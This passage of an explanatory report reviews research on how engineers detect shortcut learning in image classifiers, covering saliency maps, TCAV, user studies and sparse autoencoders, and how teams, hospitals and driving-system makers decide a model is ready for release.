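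They then compared each map with an ideal one in which only the shortcut was bright. On hand X-rays, SmoothGrad scored 0.66 for the tag but 0.20 for the blur, which has no clear place in the picture. It did much worse at showing whether a model actually used the tag:

| Images with a tag | Similarity for the faulty model | Similarity for the healthy model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
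| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The healthy model's maps resembled a picture of the tag almost as closely as the faulty model's did. An engineer who saw a bright tag in a map could easily reject a healthy model. The structural similarity scores may understate the difference a person would see, because they also count the dark areas that both maps share.

If the engineer looks only at X-rays without a tag, the maps can't highlight one. The faulty and healthy models' SmoothGrad maps of such hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of 0.39, which the researchers regard as weak. But the engineer has no healthy model for comparison, and the difference wouldn't lead anyone to a tag that isn't in the image.

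The researchers tested two other kinds of explanation. In TCAV, someone chooses a concept, such as televisions, and collects pictures with and without it. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets using the values in one of the model's layers, which gives a direction v for "more television". The software then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the living-room score:

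sensitivity = (gradient of the living-room score in that layer) · v

TCAV score = living-room images with positive sensitivity / all living-room images

A score of 0.92 means the step would raise the living-room score for 92 of 100 pictures. TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but the scores for other concepts did not reveal them. The engineer must already suspect televisions to collect pictures of them. The researchers also tried an automatic method that cuts images into candidate concepts, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed on the stripes and blur.

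The other method, *influence functions*, estimates which training images most affected the model's answer for a given picture. If someone enters a tagged X-ray and nearly all the influential images also have tags, the model may be relying on the tag. Again, the person has to choose a tagged X-ray and notice what the images have in common.

### The experiment with a control group

Adebayo and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people, of whom 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. They told some participants that the model might rely on a spurious signal and did not tell the others. Participants saw one of the three kinds of explanation or only the model's answers, and rated the models on the same five-point scale. These are the medians:

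| Explanation | Healthy model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Healthy model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that no explanation was effective for people who had not been warned about the fault. The median rating never fell below 3, so people didn't clearly reject the faulty model. But the explanations did make them somewhat more doubtful. People without explanations gave the model a 4, and the researchers mark the lower rating as statistically significant for all three kinds of explanation.

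An explanation helps people find faults only if it makes them doubt the faulty model more than the healthy one. Influence functions also lowered the healthy model's rating, so people could not tell the two apart. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the faulty model's median rating was one point below the healthy model's, whether or not people had been warned. The warning made people who used TCAV rate both models lower. They were the only group to reject the faulty model, but the warning did not widen the gap between the two.

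Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and a one-point shift can reflect a small or a large change. The experiment still shows how people rate the same faulty model without explanations, which the Delft study could not.

### Can people predict the model's mistakes?

If explanations help people understand a model, they should also help them predict when it will fail. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a model would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For every picture, participants could study 12 similar examples with the model's answers. Half the participants also saw saliency maps of the examples.

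People with maps predicted 60.7% of the model's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% without maps (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one picture out of 14. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, because the model gave that answer for 10 of the 14 pictures, including four where it was wrong. Participants didn't know this proportion, but the fact that both groups scored below 71% shows how little they had learned about the model.

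Participants did worst at predicting the model's mistakes. Across both groups, they correctly predicted 36.7% of the cases where the model missed an animal and 46.9% of those where it detected one that wasn't there. The paper's conclusion gives 43.8% and 49.2% instead, but those figures probably describe only the people with maps, because they fit that group's overall score. If so, the maps also helped people predict mistakes slightly better, though they still did worse than chance.

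The maps also changed what people paid attention to. When participants with maps named features they thought the model used, 83.9% were ones that a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline. Without maps, the share was 54.6%, and people mentioned colour and background more often. This could be harmful if the real problem is lighting. A dark kitchen is dark everywhere, so a map can't highlight the darkness as a distinct region, and someone studying the map's bright patches may stop thinking about it.

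Maps for animals the model missed were often nearly empty. For a missed horse, the map showed little evidence for "horse" but didn't show what evidence was missing. A person looking at the image may notice at once that the horse's legs are out of view.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested 1,150 people in three scenarios and found that the usefulness of saliency methods varied widely from one scenario to another. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which appears to retell these experiments, describes an extra control. One group received maps of what stands out to the human eye, which had nothing to do with the model. These people predicted the model's answers less well than people who received no map, so a poor map may harm a team's understanding of its model.

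### Counterfactuals and sparse autoencoders

More recent methods address some of the weaknesses of saliency maps. A *counterfactual* explanation is an edited picture that gets a different answer from the model. If the software adds a television and the model's answer changes from "bedroom" to "living room", an engineer can see both the object and its effect. The edit should change only one thing, and it has to be large enough to notice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a tiny alteration that looks like random noise can also change a model's answer, but this doesn't show the engineer how any object affects the answer.

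In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person looks at pairs of original and edited pictures and decides which edits to use for retraining. The researchers included a control that accepts or rejects edits at random. If the model improved as much with random decisions, the improvement would come from the extra pictures rather than the person's judgement. This is a good way to test a correction, but it doesn't test whether people can find faults, because the software has already found the edits that the person judges.

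*DEXTER* (2025) explains a classifier in words and generated pictures. In one model, none of the five most important features for the class "dog sled" included a sled. A hundred online workers judged how well the pictures matched what the classifier focused on. They didn't have to decide whether a model was faulty, so their answers don't show whether the pictures would help an engineer find a shortcut.

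A *sparse autoencoder* tries to list a model's features without anyone naming them first. It takes the list of numbers x from one of the model's layers and converts it into a longer list f in which most values are zero. It then reconstructs the original numbers from f:

f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x′ = Cf + d

loss = |x − x′|² + λ × (sum of the values in f)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts A, b, C and d to make the reconstruction accurate, while the last term penalises using many features at once, so a larger λ leaves fewer active. Ideally, one value in f rises for televisions and another for beds. An engineer could look at the pictures where a feature has its highest values, guess that it stands for televisions, set it to zero and see whether "living room" becomes less likely.

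The ability to test an explanation is a major attraction of sparse autoencoders. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists testing through controlled experiments among the requirements for a good explanation, along with being understandable and allowing precise changes to the model. Unlike TCAV, sparse autoencoders might also reveal a concept the user hadn't suspected, such as a television.

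But someone has to look through the features. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), people inspected the images that activated a feature most strongly and found that they shared meaningful visual concepts. The paper describes features numbered 511 and 3067, so there are at least a few thousand to check. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) evaluates the features with automatic measures and by using them to steer image generators. This evidence concerns whether the features are meaningful and affect the model. An engineer could still overlook a clear feature for televisions among thousands of others, or see it and consider it natural for a living room.

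### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in what people had to find and in what the researchers compared.

| Study | Did people know what to suspect? | Could a map point to the fault? | Was there a group without explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balayn and colleagues, 2022 | Not at first, but researchers later raised four failures | Yes, for objects such as cacti | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | No | Yes for backgrounds, no for labels | No |
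| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Only some participants | Yes for tags and stripes, hardly for blur | Yes |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues, 2020 | No planted fault | Often not, because lighting and colour have no single place | Yes |

Early demonstrations of explanations often used a fault that the researchers already knew about. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe one from 2016, in which a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. People saw the model's answers first and then the explanations, and their trust fell. Snow is easy to see and clearly isn't part of a wolf. The study had no separate comparison group, so the researchers could not tell whether looking at the same mistakes twice would have made people more suspicious even without explanations.

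The number of images also matters, because individual maps are unreliable. Suppose a healthy model's maps highlight the television in 70% of living rooms and a faulty model's maps do so in 80%. Four maps would all highlight the television 24% of the time with the healthy model and 41% with the faulty one, so this result would be weak evidence of which model produced them. Over 200 living rooms, the expected counts are 140 and 160, and chance would usually move each by only about six. A table of concepts like the one in the Delft software can reveal such a difference if the engineer has some idea of what a healthy model would do.

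People's own knowledge complicates experiments with pictures. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that studies have often used tasks in which people can spot errors for themselves, and have measured trust more often than understanding. If someone rejects a model because it calls a beagle a pug, that doesn't show that the map helped. The Delft participants, by contrast, knew little about birds and couldn't always interpret the maps, so they depended on the page of expert knowledge.

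### The reply from defenders of explanations

People who find explanations useful can fairly object that most of the controlled experiments bear little resemblance to real debugging. Many participants were not engineers, and they saw only a few images from a model someone else had built. The Delft participants, by contrast, could compare images, search for concepts and move between maps and words, and most found real faults within an hour. An engineer who has worked with the same X-rays for a year would also know which objects in them are out of place.

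Defenders can also point to the ratings in the 2022 experiment, because a tester who lowers a rating from 4 to 3 has not rejected the model but may decide to run another test before release. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't know about, and concludes that some may be able to.

Even Adebayo and colleagues say explanations can help when someone already suspects a visible shortcut. That suspicion could come from slice discovery or a colleague's guess. They advise choosing images that contain the shortcut and generating explanations for the class linked to it. For the room classifier, the team would make maps for "living room" from pictures with televisions, including pictures of bedrooms. The team would still need to cover the television or test the model on more bedrooms, because the map may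 also highlight the television for a model that doesn't use the shortcut.

This reply is convincing for objects that a person can see and recognise as irrelevant. It doesn't hold for mislabelled images, whose maps look normal, or for blur and poor lighting, which aren't confined to one part of the picture. For those, a team would do better to check the labels directly, or to measure accuracy separately on sharp and blurred images.

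## How do teams decide that a model is ready for release?

Balayn and colleagues asked participants in the 2023 interviews how they would judge whether the room classifier was ready, and the answers varied widely. Participants had some minimum requirements (Participant 8, for example, would not accept overfitting), and they would accept more of one kind of failure in exchange for less of another. But none described a precise way to judge how serious a failure was or when such a trade was acceptable.

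### Where the bar comes from

Some participants set a numerical threshold for release. Participant 4 accepted 80% accuracy for a first model but wanted more than 95% for release, because the users are blind and safety comes first. A team can easily check whether a model meets a threshold, but it must first decide which images to test on and how many. If a model gets 190 of 200 images right, its measured accuracy is 95%, but the confidence interval still runs from about 91% to 97%.

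Others would compare the model with an existing one. Participant 9 could not name an acceptable accuracy because they did not know how hard the task was. An earlier model's score gives a rough idea of what is achievable if both models are tested on the same images, but it doesn't show what users need. A model that scores 80%, up from 70%, may still be too unreliable for a blind person to depend on.

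Participant 7 would find out how often people agree on the labels, and would not expect the model to do better than that. A model can meet this standard and still get pictures wrong that people agree on. If two people disagree about 10 of 100 pictures, all of them open-plan rooms, a model that gets 10 pictures wrong would meet the standard even if 8 of them were ordinary kitchens that both people recognised at once. Medicine has a similar problem. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025) summarises research discussions in which participants asked how to measure a decision-support tool when the human annotators disagree.

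Participant 14 would ask what the business was happy to put into production. Participants who left the decision to clients or subject experts considered those people better qualified to make it or more responsible for it. Participant 11 wanted as much accuracy as possible, a goal with no defined stopping point.

Some participants needed more than a single figure for the whole model, because they would accept errors in one class to do better in another. If kitchens mattered most, Participant 7 would be satisfied with high recall for kitchens and would not mind if the model confused dining rooms and living rooms. The team would also need a minimum precision for kitchens, because a model that always answers "kitchen" has 100% recall for that class.

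A team has to work out what each kind of error would lead to before choosing between precision and recall. In a self-driving car, a pedestrian detector with low recall misses people, while one with low precision makes the car brake when nobody is there. Participant 10 thought recall mattered less than precision for self-driving cars, which is doubtful for this kind of detector.

### When experts excused an error

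Participants with little vision experience treated correcting failures as a way to raise the metrics. The experts used the metrics as a first indication, then looked at individual images and discounted or excused errors for five reasons.

| Ground | Example from the interviews | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The label is doubtful | Participant 3 no longer counted a kitchen called "dining room" as an error after understanding why the model chose that answer | The reason turns out to be a bad feature |
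| People make the same mistake | Participant 7 tolerated some errors on pictures that confuse people too | The user has no way to check the answer |
| The case is rare | Participant 14 accepted a mistake on a kind of bathroom that might occur once in a million | The mistake could injure someone, or one user meets it every day |
| The model was not confident | Participant 14 accepted an answer of 60% dining room and 39% kitchen | The user hears only "dining room" |
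| An expert accepts it | Participant 14 left the judgement of specific mistakes to experts | The expert has seen few of the errors, or doesn't know how people will use the answers |

Balayn and colleagues consider all of these grounds questionable when the stakes are high, except the expert's acceptance. But an expert can misjudge the stakes. For example, an interior designer could explain why a picture looks like a dining room without knowing how a blind visitor would use that answer.

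Correcting doubtful labels tends to inflate a model's measured accuracy, because people mostly check the images it got wrong. Suppose the model gets 170 of 200 images right and the team decides that 10 of the 30 errors had doubtful labels. Counting those 10 as right raises accuracy from 85% to 90%. Some of the 170 right answers may have equally doubtful labels, but nobody has checked them. A fairer method would be to have someone review the labels of a random sample of all 200 images without seeing the model's answers.

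Low confidence excuses a wrong answer only if the app acts on it, for example by saying "dining room or kitchen". The team also has to check that the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. Roughly 60% of the answers given a probability of about 0.6 should be right. If only 35% are, the probabilities overstate how reliable those answers are.

A test set can't establish that something is as rare as one in a million pictures. If a certain kind of bathroom appears in none of 5,000 randomly chosen user photographs, it could still appear in as many as one in about 1,700 of all user photographs. At that rate, an app that receives 50,000 pictures a day would get about 30 showing that kind of bathroom.

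The five grounds for excusing errors together cover a lot of errors. A team that chooses among them after seeing the results could excuse enough errors to meet almost any release threshold. It could guard against this by writing down beforehand which errors it will excuse, and by giving the client the accuracy both with and without those errors counted.

### Why equal accuracy can hide unequal harm

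According to Balayn and colleagues, the experts tried to assign different severities to groups of errors as they came across them, but had no clear process for doing so. A team can make such judgements explicit by giving each kind of mistake a cost:

total cost = sum over all kinds of mistake of (number of mistakes × cost of one)

Suppose models A and B each make 30 errors in 200 images, so both are 85% accurate. The team scores each error by how serious it is. Calling a dining room a living room scores 1, while telling a blind user that a kitchen is a bedroom scores 5, because the user might put a hand on a hot hob. A third model, C, makes more errors than either, but none of this serious kind.

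| Model | Errors of cost 1 | Errors of cost 5 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 85% | 30 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 85% | 20 + 50 = 70 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 80% | 40 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish A from B, although B's errors cost more than twice as much as A's. C has the lowest accuracy, but its errors cost less than B's.

Nobody can show that the serious mistake deserves a weight of exactly 5, but the team often doesn't need an exact figure. If the serious mistake has weight c, model B's weighted total is 20 + 10c, which is more than C's 40 whenever c is greater than 2. To prefer C to B, the team and the client only have to agree that missing a kitchen is more than twice as bad as confusing a dining room with a living room. For A and B, any weight above 1 gives the same ranking.

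*FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of consensus recommendations for medical imaging, also advises using metrics that reflect how serious false alarms are compared with missed cases. It notes that a model for cancer screening needs a different metric from one that helps doctors choose a treatment.

The severity of a mistake also depends on what the user does next. A sighted user who hears "bedroom" in a kitchen will ignore the app. The Delft participants gave little thought to how people and the model would work together, so they may have misjudged severity even where they agreed with each other.

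### Who takes part in the decision

For most Delft participants, handling failures involved other people. Balayn and colleagues describe four groups, each with its own part in the decision.

| Group | What they provide or decide | A difficulty in the room scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers | How they processed the data and what they have already tried | The intern has left |
| The client | The requirements and the final decision | The client may know only the overall accuracy |
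| Subject experts | Which features to expect and which mistakes are acceptable | It isn't obvious who is an expert on rooms |
| Users | What an ambiguous picture should count as | Blind users can't judge a photograph by eye |

Participant 7 would show unclear pictures to people as similar as possible to the end users and ask whether they saw a bedroom or a living room. The team would have to ask blind users different questions, such as which rooms they most need to recognise and what they would do after a wrong answer. Their replies would help the team decide how serious each kind of error is in the previous example.

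Participant 14 expected the client to make the final decision, depending on how critical the situation was. But the client usually learns about the model from the developers, who also have to convince the client and the users that it works. If the developers report only that accuracy is 85%, the client can't distinguish the model from another with the same accuracy.

Balayn and colleagues report that developers had trouble reaching subject experts, and that people in different roles often lacked a shared vocabulary. A client who hears "90% recall for kitchens" may think that 90% of the images the app labels as kitchens really are kitchens, when that share (the precision) could be much lower. Developers could avoid this confusion by saying that the app misses one kitchen in ten.

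### How safe is safe enough on the road?

This decision is harder for companies that build self-driving systems, because a wrong one can kill people. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries, seven of them recruited through existing contacts. The interviews covered whole driving systems, including perception, the part that interprets data from cameras and other sensors.

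These practitioners also combined measurements with judgement. They used requirements they had set before testing, success and collision rates, and coverage (the share of relevant driving situations that the tests include). Two relied partly on experience when the boundary was unclear, and two said that time and resources affected how much they tested.

Participant 8 in this study treated certification tests as a minimum and human drivers' statistics as a higher standard. Participant 7 in Delft, by contrast, would use human performance to excuse errors. Comparing a system with competing ones was difficult because companies rarely publish comparable results.

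Some companies released their systems in phases, each with a target for the distance driven. These targets can be large. Suppose human drivers have a certain kind of crash once per million kilometres. A system with the same crash rate would have about a 5% chance (e^−3) of driving three million kilometres without one. The company therefore needs about three million crash-free kilometres before it can be 95% confident that its system does no worse than people. One crash would raise the distance to about 4.7 million. If engineers retrain the model halfway through, the earlier kilometres are evidence about a different model.

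Participant 1 organised the evidence in a diagram that divides the claim "the system is safe" into smaller claims and links each one to test results. The participant still found it difficult to say what counts as "safe enough", which involves ethical and legal judgement as well as engineering. A similar diagram for the room classifier would include the claim that it works on users' photographs, with no results to support it. This would make the missing test hard to overlook, though it wouldn't determine how accurate the app must be.

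Participant 7 in the driving study described models that behaved differently after engineers compressed them to run on a vehicle's computer. The same could happen when a team moves the room classifier to a phone, so the team should test the version it will release.

### Requirements and labels that change

Release criteria can also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers who work on vehicle perception for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*. They found that teams retrained models and replaced sensors faster than they updated the written requirements and repeated the tests. When a system that had only detected objects began to predict their movements, people expected a certain accuracy and reaction time that nobody had written down as acceptance criteria.

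Rules from outside the company also changed. One engineering manager said teams used to prepare for a single set of tests from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, but countries had begun to adapt the tests. The same model can then meet the requirements in one market but not in another.

Measured accuracy also depends on the labels in the test set, and therefore on the instructions given to annotators. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) studied these instructions through 19 interviews at six companies and four research organisations. Interviewees described cases that the instructions did not settle, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Annotators also drew different boxes when told to mark only the visible part of an object. The companies developed the instructions with annotators and subject experts, tracked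 versions, and consulted standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electronics in road vehicles.

Teams often measured how well annotators agreed with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 pictures into kitchens and dining rooms. Each calls 80 of them kitchens, and they agree on 90 of the 100. If they had sorted the pictures at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69, lower than the raw agreement of 0.90. People can still disagree about unusual cases when kappa is high, and interviewees said these cases often had no definitive answer.

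When teams saved money by halving the share of labels that people reviewed by hand, mistakes remained in the unchecked data. One interviewee estimated that fixing labelling errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly the first time. For the room classifier, the team should at least decide how to label an open-plan kitchen before it measures accuracy. If it changes the rule later, it has to relabel the test set and run the old model again to tell whether the new model is better.

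### How hospitals approve a model

Hospitals usually buy imaging models instead of building them, so evidence from hospitals is about deciding whether to use a finished product. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed a programme to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans in 66 of England's public hospital organisations, called trusts. They interviewed 51 people, including radiologists, managers and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

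Regional panels chose the products from suppliers that had shown they met national requirements for medical devices, data protection and computer security. Panel members scored between four and nine bids in each region on clinical effectiveness, cost and other criteria. They scored separately before agreeing on a choice, which limits the influence of one confident colleague. But some members felt unable to tell the bids apart, and others received so much technical material that they could have missed something important. Some regions asked members to score only the criteria in their own field. Fairness was a required criterion, but interviewees said it generally did not change the choice, and some saw it as a formality.

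After the purchase, each trust had to connect the product to its own computers. Staff tested the model on past scans and then ran it in *shadow mode*, where it processes new scans without affecting care. The trust's committees also had to approve its data handling and patient safety. In one trust, the Clinical Safety Officer joined a project meeting to assess the list of possible hazards, which sped up approval. Elsewhere, projects waited for committees that met infrequently. The programme expected the first models to be in use in December 2023, but by June 2025 only 43 of the 66 trusts were using theirs.

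Staff had to read each scan before looking at the model's result, and their own reading took precedence. This gave them a chance to catch a wrong answer, whereas a blind user of the room app often had no such chance. But some products also set the order in which staff read the scans, so a mistake could still delay an urgent case before anyone had looked at it. Senior clinicians asked who would be accountable if a condition was missed, and the training did not address their concerns.

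Other hospitals also tested models on their own scans. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, staff at one Swedish department considered it vital to test models on past local scans, and wanted it to be clear who was responsible for following up what the model flagged. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes a British teaching hospital whose AI board includes clinicians, technical experts and managers, and works with a group that represents patients. In *Use First, Trust Later?*, many of the 65 managers and physicians interviewed at four Israeli hospitals criticised the lack of clear rules for introducing AI, though it also left them room to experiment.

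*Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* describes an unusually exact standard for release. The hospital first tested its products on 10,000 past cases. Two experts decided the right answer for each case, and a third settled disputes. In a three-month pilot, the model and a radiologist then read scans independently, and the hospital put the model into full use after they agreed on more than 90% of them. Agreement can be misleading when a disease is rare. If 5% of scans show a disease, a model that never reports it will still agree with a perfect radiologist 95% of the time. A hospital should also require a minimum recall for each disease that matters.

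*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) grades models by the evidence supporting them rather than by a score. R1 means that the model has been shown to work with the hospital's software, R2 that its developers have validated it internally, R3 that it has passed validation on outside data, and R4 that it is in use on new cases. The intern's classifier has been tested only on images from his own web search, so it has some of the evidence for R2 and none for R3, whatever its accuracy.

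The room team could adapt shadow mode to collect the users' photographs it lacks. Volunteers would photograph rooms in their homes, the app would record its answers without speaking them, and sighted people would label the pictures. To measure an accuracy of about 90% to within two percentage points, the team would need nearly 900 photographs, and more to measure accuracy separately for each type of room. The photographs should also come from many homes, because ten pictures of the same kitchen provide little more information than one.

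## What help do teams still lack?

The engineer who takes over the intern's room classifier has a confusion matrix and a few example images, but can't ask the intern about them. In the 2023 interviews, participants mentioned some difficulties they would have in that position. Balayn and colleagues inferred other needs from what participants skipped or did badly. These inferred needs are less certain because they depend on the researchers being right about what would have helped.

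| Need | What participants said or did | What Balayn and colleagues inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on the order of work | A few lacked confidence in their process | Practitioners need suggested steps and warnings about pitfalls |
| Quick tests of a hypothesis | They called such tests difficult, and only three described one | Faster tests would save retraining |
| Comparison of model versions | They retrained repeatedly | Tools should show what changed between versions |
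| Records of past experiments | They asked how the intern had processed the images | Teams should write down experiments and the reasons for them |
| A shared library | They often referred to similar cases from their own work | Practitioners should pool failures, methods and remedies |
| Access to subject experts | They had trouble reaching experts | Experts should be able to contribute remotely and in their own time |
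| Training | They had learned from colleagues, blog posts and experience | Courses should teach failure handling |

Participants stated the needs for quick tests and access to experts fairly directly. They also wanted to know how the intern had processed the data, which is part of the need for records. The other needs are mainly the researchers' conclusions.

### The question bank

Balayn and colleagues also compiled a list of questions that practitioners may have to answer when they handle failures, modelled on Liao, Gruen and Miller's 2020 question bank for explainable AI. They collected the questions participants asked from the transcripts, then added questions that participants' actions implied. Someone who opens the training curves, for example, probably wants to know whether the model has overfitted. The list doesn't show which questions were asked and which were inferred, or how many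 participants had each one.

This table paraphrases some of the questions. The last column lists all the questions that Balayn and colleagues marked as little studied, either in research on practice or in technical work.

| Topic | Example | Little studied |
|---|---|---|
| Input | How did someone process the images? | Does the test set cover every situation the model can meet in use? |
| Performance | For what kinds of image does the model make errors? | Are there unknown unknowns? |
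| Expectations | What should the model use to distinguish these two classes? | What performance should we expect, and on which metrics? Is this answer really wrong, or can we accept it? |
| Model structure | How did someone set the parameters? | |
| Training | Is the model overfitting? | |
| Features, whole model | Which visual elements does it use for this class? | |
| Features, one image | What led to this answer? | |
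| Features, compared | Which features differ between these classes? | |
| Questionable features | Does it give right answers using wrong features? | Should it use more visual elements for this image or class? Should it learn additional features? |
| What if | What would it answer if this image changed? | |
| Iterations | Have the features changed since the last correction? | How can we improve the model? Should we work on the data, or on the algorithm and training settings? |

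The questions about expectations, the model's design and training, and repeated corrections were not in the 2020 bank. The marks reflect the researchers' judgement in 2023. One is debatable, because their paper cites several earlier studies of unknown unknowns.

A team could apply five of the questions to the room classifier, starting with whether the test set covers real use. The team lists situations in which a blind person might take a photograph, counts the test images for each, and finds no bedrooms with a television. It then asks what the model should use to distinguish a living room from a bedroom. The team's list includes beds and sofas but not televisions, because people keep televisions in both rooms.

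Next, the team checks whether the model gets right answers using the wrong features. It covers the television in 50 images that the model recognised as living rooms, and the answer changes for 30 of them. Covering a patch of wall of the same size changes only 2. The team decides to work on the data and collects images of bedrooms with televisions, because a new architecture would still learn from images in which every living room has a television. If covering the televisions had made no difference and the training loss had stayed high, the model would have been a better place to start.

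After retraining, the team asks whether the features have changed and repeats the test on the same 50 pictures. If only 6 answers change this time, the model probably relies less on televisions. The team should also check that recall for living rooms hasn't fallen.

The question bank doesn't put its questions in order, though a team that started with the confusion matrix might never have considered the televisions. Balayn and colleagues did not test whether people who use the bank find more faults.

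### Guidance without a fixed procedure

Balayn and colleagues reject a single standard process because the right one depends on the product, the organisation and who is responsible for what, and because practitioners need freedom to find uses for new kinds of evidence. But the researchers also found that the participants' improvised methods missed important failures. They recommend guidance with high-level steps, intermediate goals, and examples of corrections and pitfalls, but leave open whether it should be a tutorial, a checklist or an interactive tool.

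A lack of structure can't fully explain the missed failures. The experts had the clearest order of work, yet they considered the contents of the images last. All participants also received a blank template, with circles for objectives and actions and arrows to show what led from one to the next. It could help them organise their thoughts, but nothing on it would remind them to consider users' photographs. Many experienced participants did discuss proactive search once the interviewers prompted them, which suggests that a few well-chosen questions could help people who wouldn't benefit from a long procedure.

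A team could therefore require engineers to answer certain questions before release and let them choose how. For example, it could ask for evidence that the test images resemble users' photographs, and engineers might get that evidence from a new dataset, a trial or a comparison of brightness. The risk is that people fill in the answer without doing the work.

*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* reports on later interviews with four academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience. They wanted tools that analyse how training is going and suggest what to do. One said that if the test loss keeps rising, the tool should advise, "Try decreasing the learning rate, increasing layers, or adding more data."

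This example also shows why advice is hard to automate. More data may help an overfitted model, but more layers could make it worse. The tool would have to identify the cause of the rising loss before recommending anything.

Two of the four interviewees were sceptical of tools that do everything. One thought such a tool would be hard to maintain as datasets and fields changed. The other pointed out that a tool with more functions relies on more assumptions, so one of them will fail sooner. The interviewees preferred separate tools that people could adapt and combine.

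*Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) presents mlguide, a program that gives more structured guidance. It stores rules taken from research. Each rule states that a method has a certain property under certain conditions, and has a degree of belief attached. The program ranks the suitable methods in a table and leaves the choice to the user. It is designed for beginners, and experienced engineers may not need or follow the same advice.

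The software by Yuan and colleagues divides the work into four stages: reviewing performance, searching for weak groups, forming a hypothesis and checking it. Engineers can return to any stage. Five of the six working vision engineers who tried it began with the table of weak groups, but they worked in different ways after that.

Two engineers examined the same model, which generates views of an object from new angles. The first noticed large errors on containers and searched for "plant container with hole", which returned 22 objects, 7 of them in the weak group being studied. Without those 7, the rest of the group was no longer significantly worse than the whole dataset. The second engineer, who knew the model better, recognised a toy car with a bunny on top, photographed from below. The model often does badly with input from certain angles, and from below it could hardly show the bunny.

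A rigid procedure might have produced only one of these two explanations. Both are plausible but uncertain. For example, removing objects from a group makes it smaller, so a real difference is harder to detect.

### Testing an idea without retraining

The six engineers who used Yuan and colleagues' software found its search especially useful for testing hypotheses. One said that search alone was enough to check an idea quickly, and another praised the software for "quick and dirty checks". Four later supplied their own data, used the software on it and gave more feedback.

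The search relies on CLIP, which has trouble with negation and numbers. A team comparing kitchens with and without stools may therefore search for "kitchens without stools" and get kitchens that have them. The team can instead search for kitchens with stools, check the results by eye, and treat the remaining kitchens as the other group, but this works only if the search finds nearly all the kitchens with stools.

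Four practitioners also compared *HiBug2* with an older version by using both to find groups of images on which a bear-species classifier performed poorly. According to *HiBug2*, all four preferred the new version on every criterion, including how useful the groups were for improving the model. But they compared only these two research tools, so their preference doesn't show that either is better than their usual methods.

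If a dataset has no bedrooms with televisions, a search can't find any, but an image editor can create them. *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images* (2024) builds on LANCE, a method that automates this process. One model writes a caption for a test image, and a language model changes part of it, for example from "a bedroom with a bed" to "a bedroom with a bed and a television". An image generator then edits the picture to match the new caption, and the software measures how the classifier's predictions change.

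The editor may also make unrequested changes. If it adds a television but also turns the bed into a sofa, the answer "living room" is no longer evidence of a fault. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes software that checks for this problem. It traces the exact outline of the edited object, using the edited picture if the object was added and the original if it was changed or removed. It accepts the edit only if enough has changed inside the outline and little has changed outside it.

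The team could use a picture if the edit changed 95% of the pixels inside the television's outline and 1% of those outside it. If an edit changes 15% of the pixels outside the outline, the software should reject it, because the bed may look different. This check could still wrongly reject a realistic television that casts light on the wall, or miss a small change outside the outline that matters to the classifier.

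Both methods test models automatically, but an engineer would still have to decide which edits are worth making.

Retraining a model to check whether a correction works also takes a long time. Balayn and colleagues suggest estimating the effect with a simpler model that trains faster. *MLE-World* (2026) uses a trained model to predict the outcome of a machine-learning experiment. Its scoring rules compare the causes of crashes as well as the main quality measures. For instance, a run with 1,000 inputs and 998 labels counts as having the same fault as one with 500 inputs and 499 labels, because the numbers of inputs and labels don't match in either run.

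With such predictions, a team could avoid starting a run that will crash. But a correct forecast of overall accuracy wouldn't show whether the retrained classifier still relied on televisions.

### Comparing one version with the next

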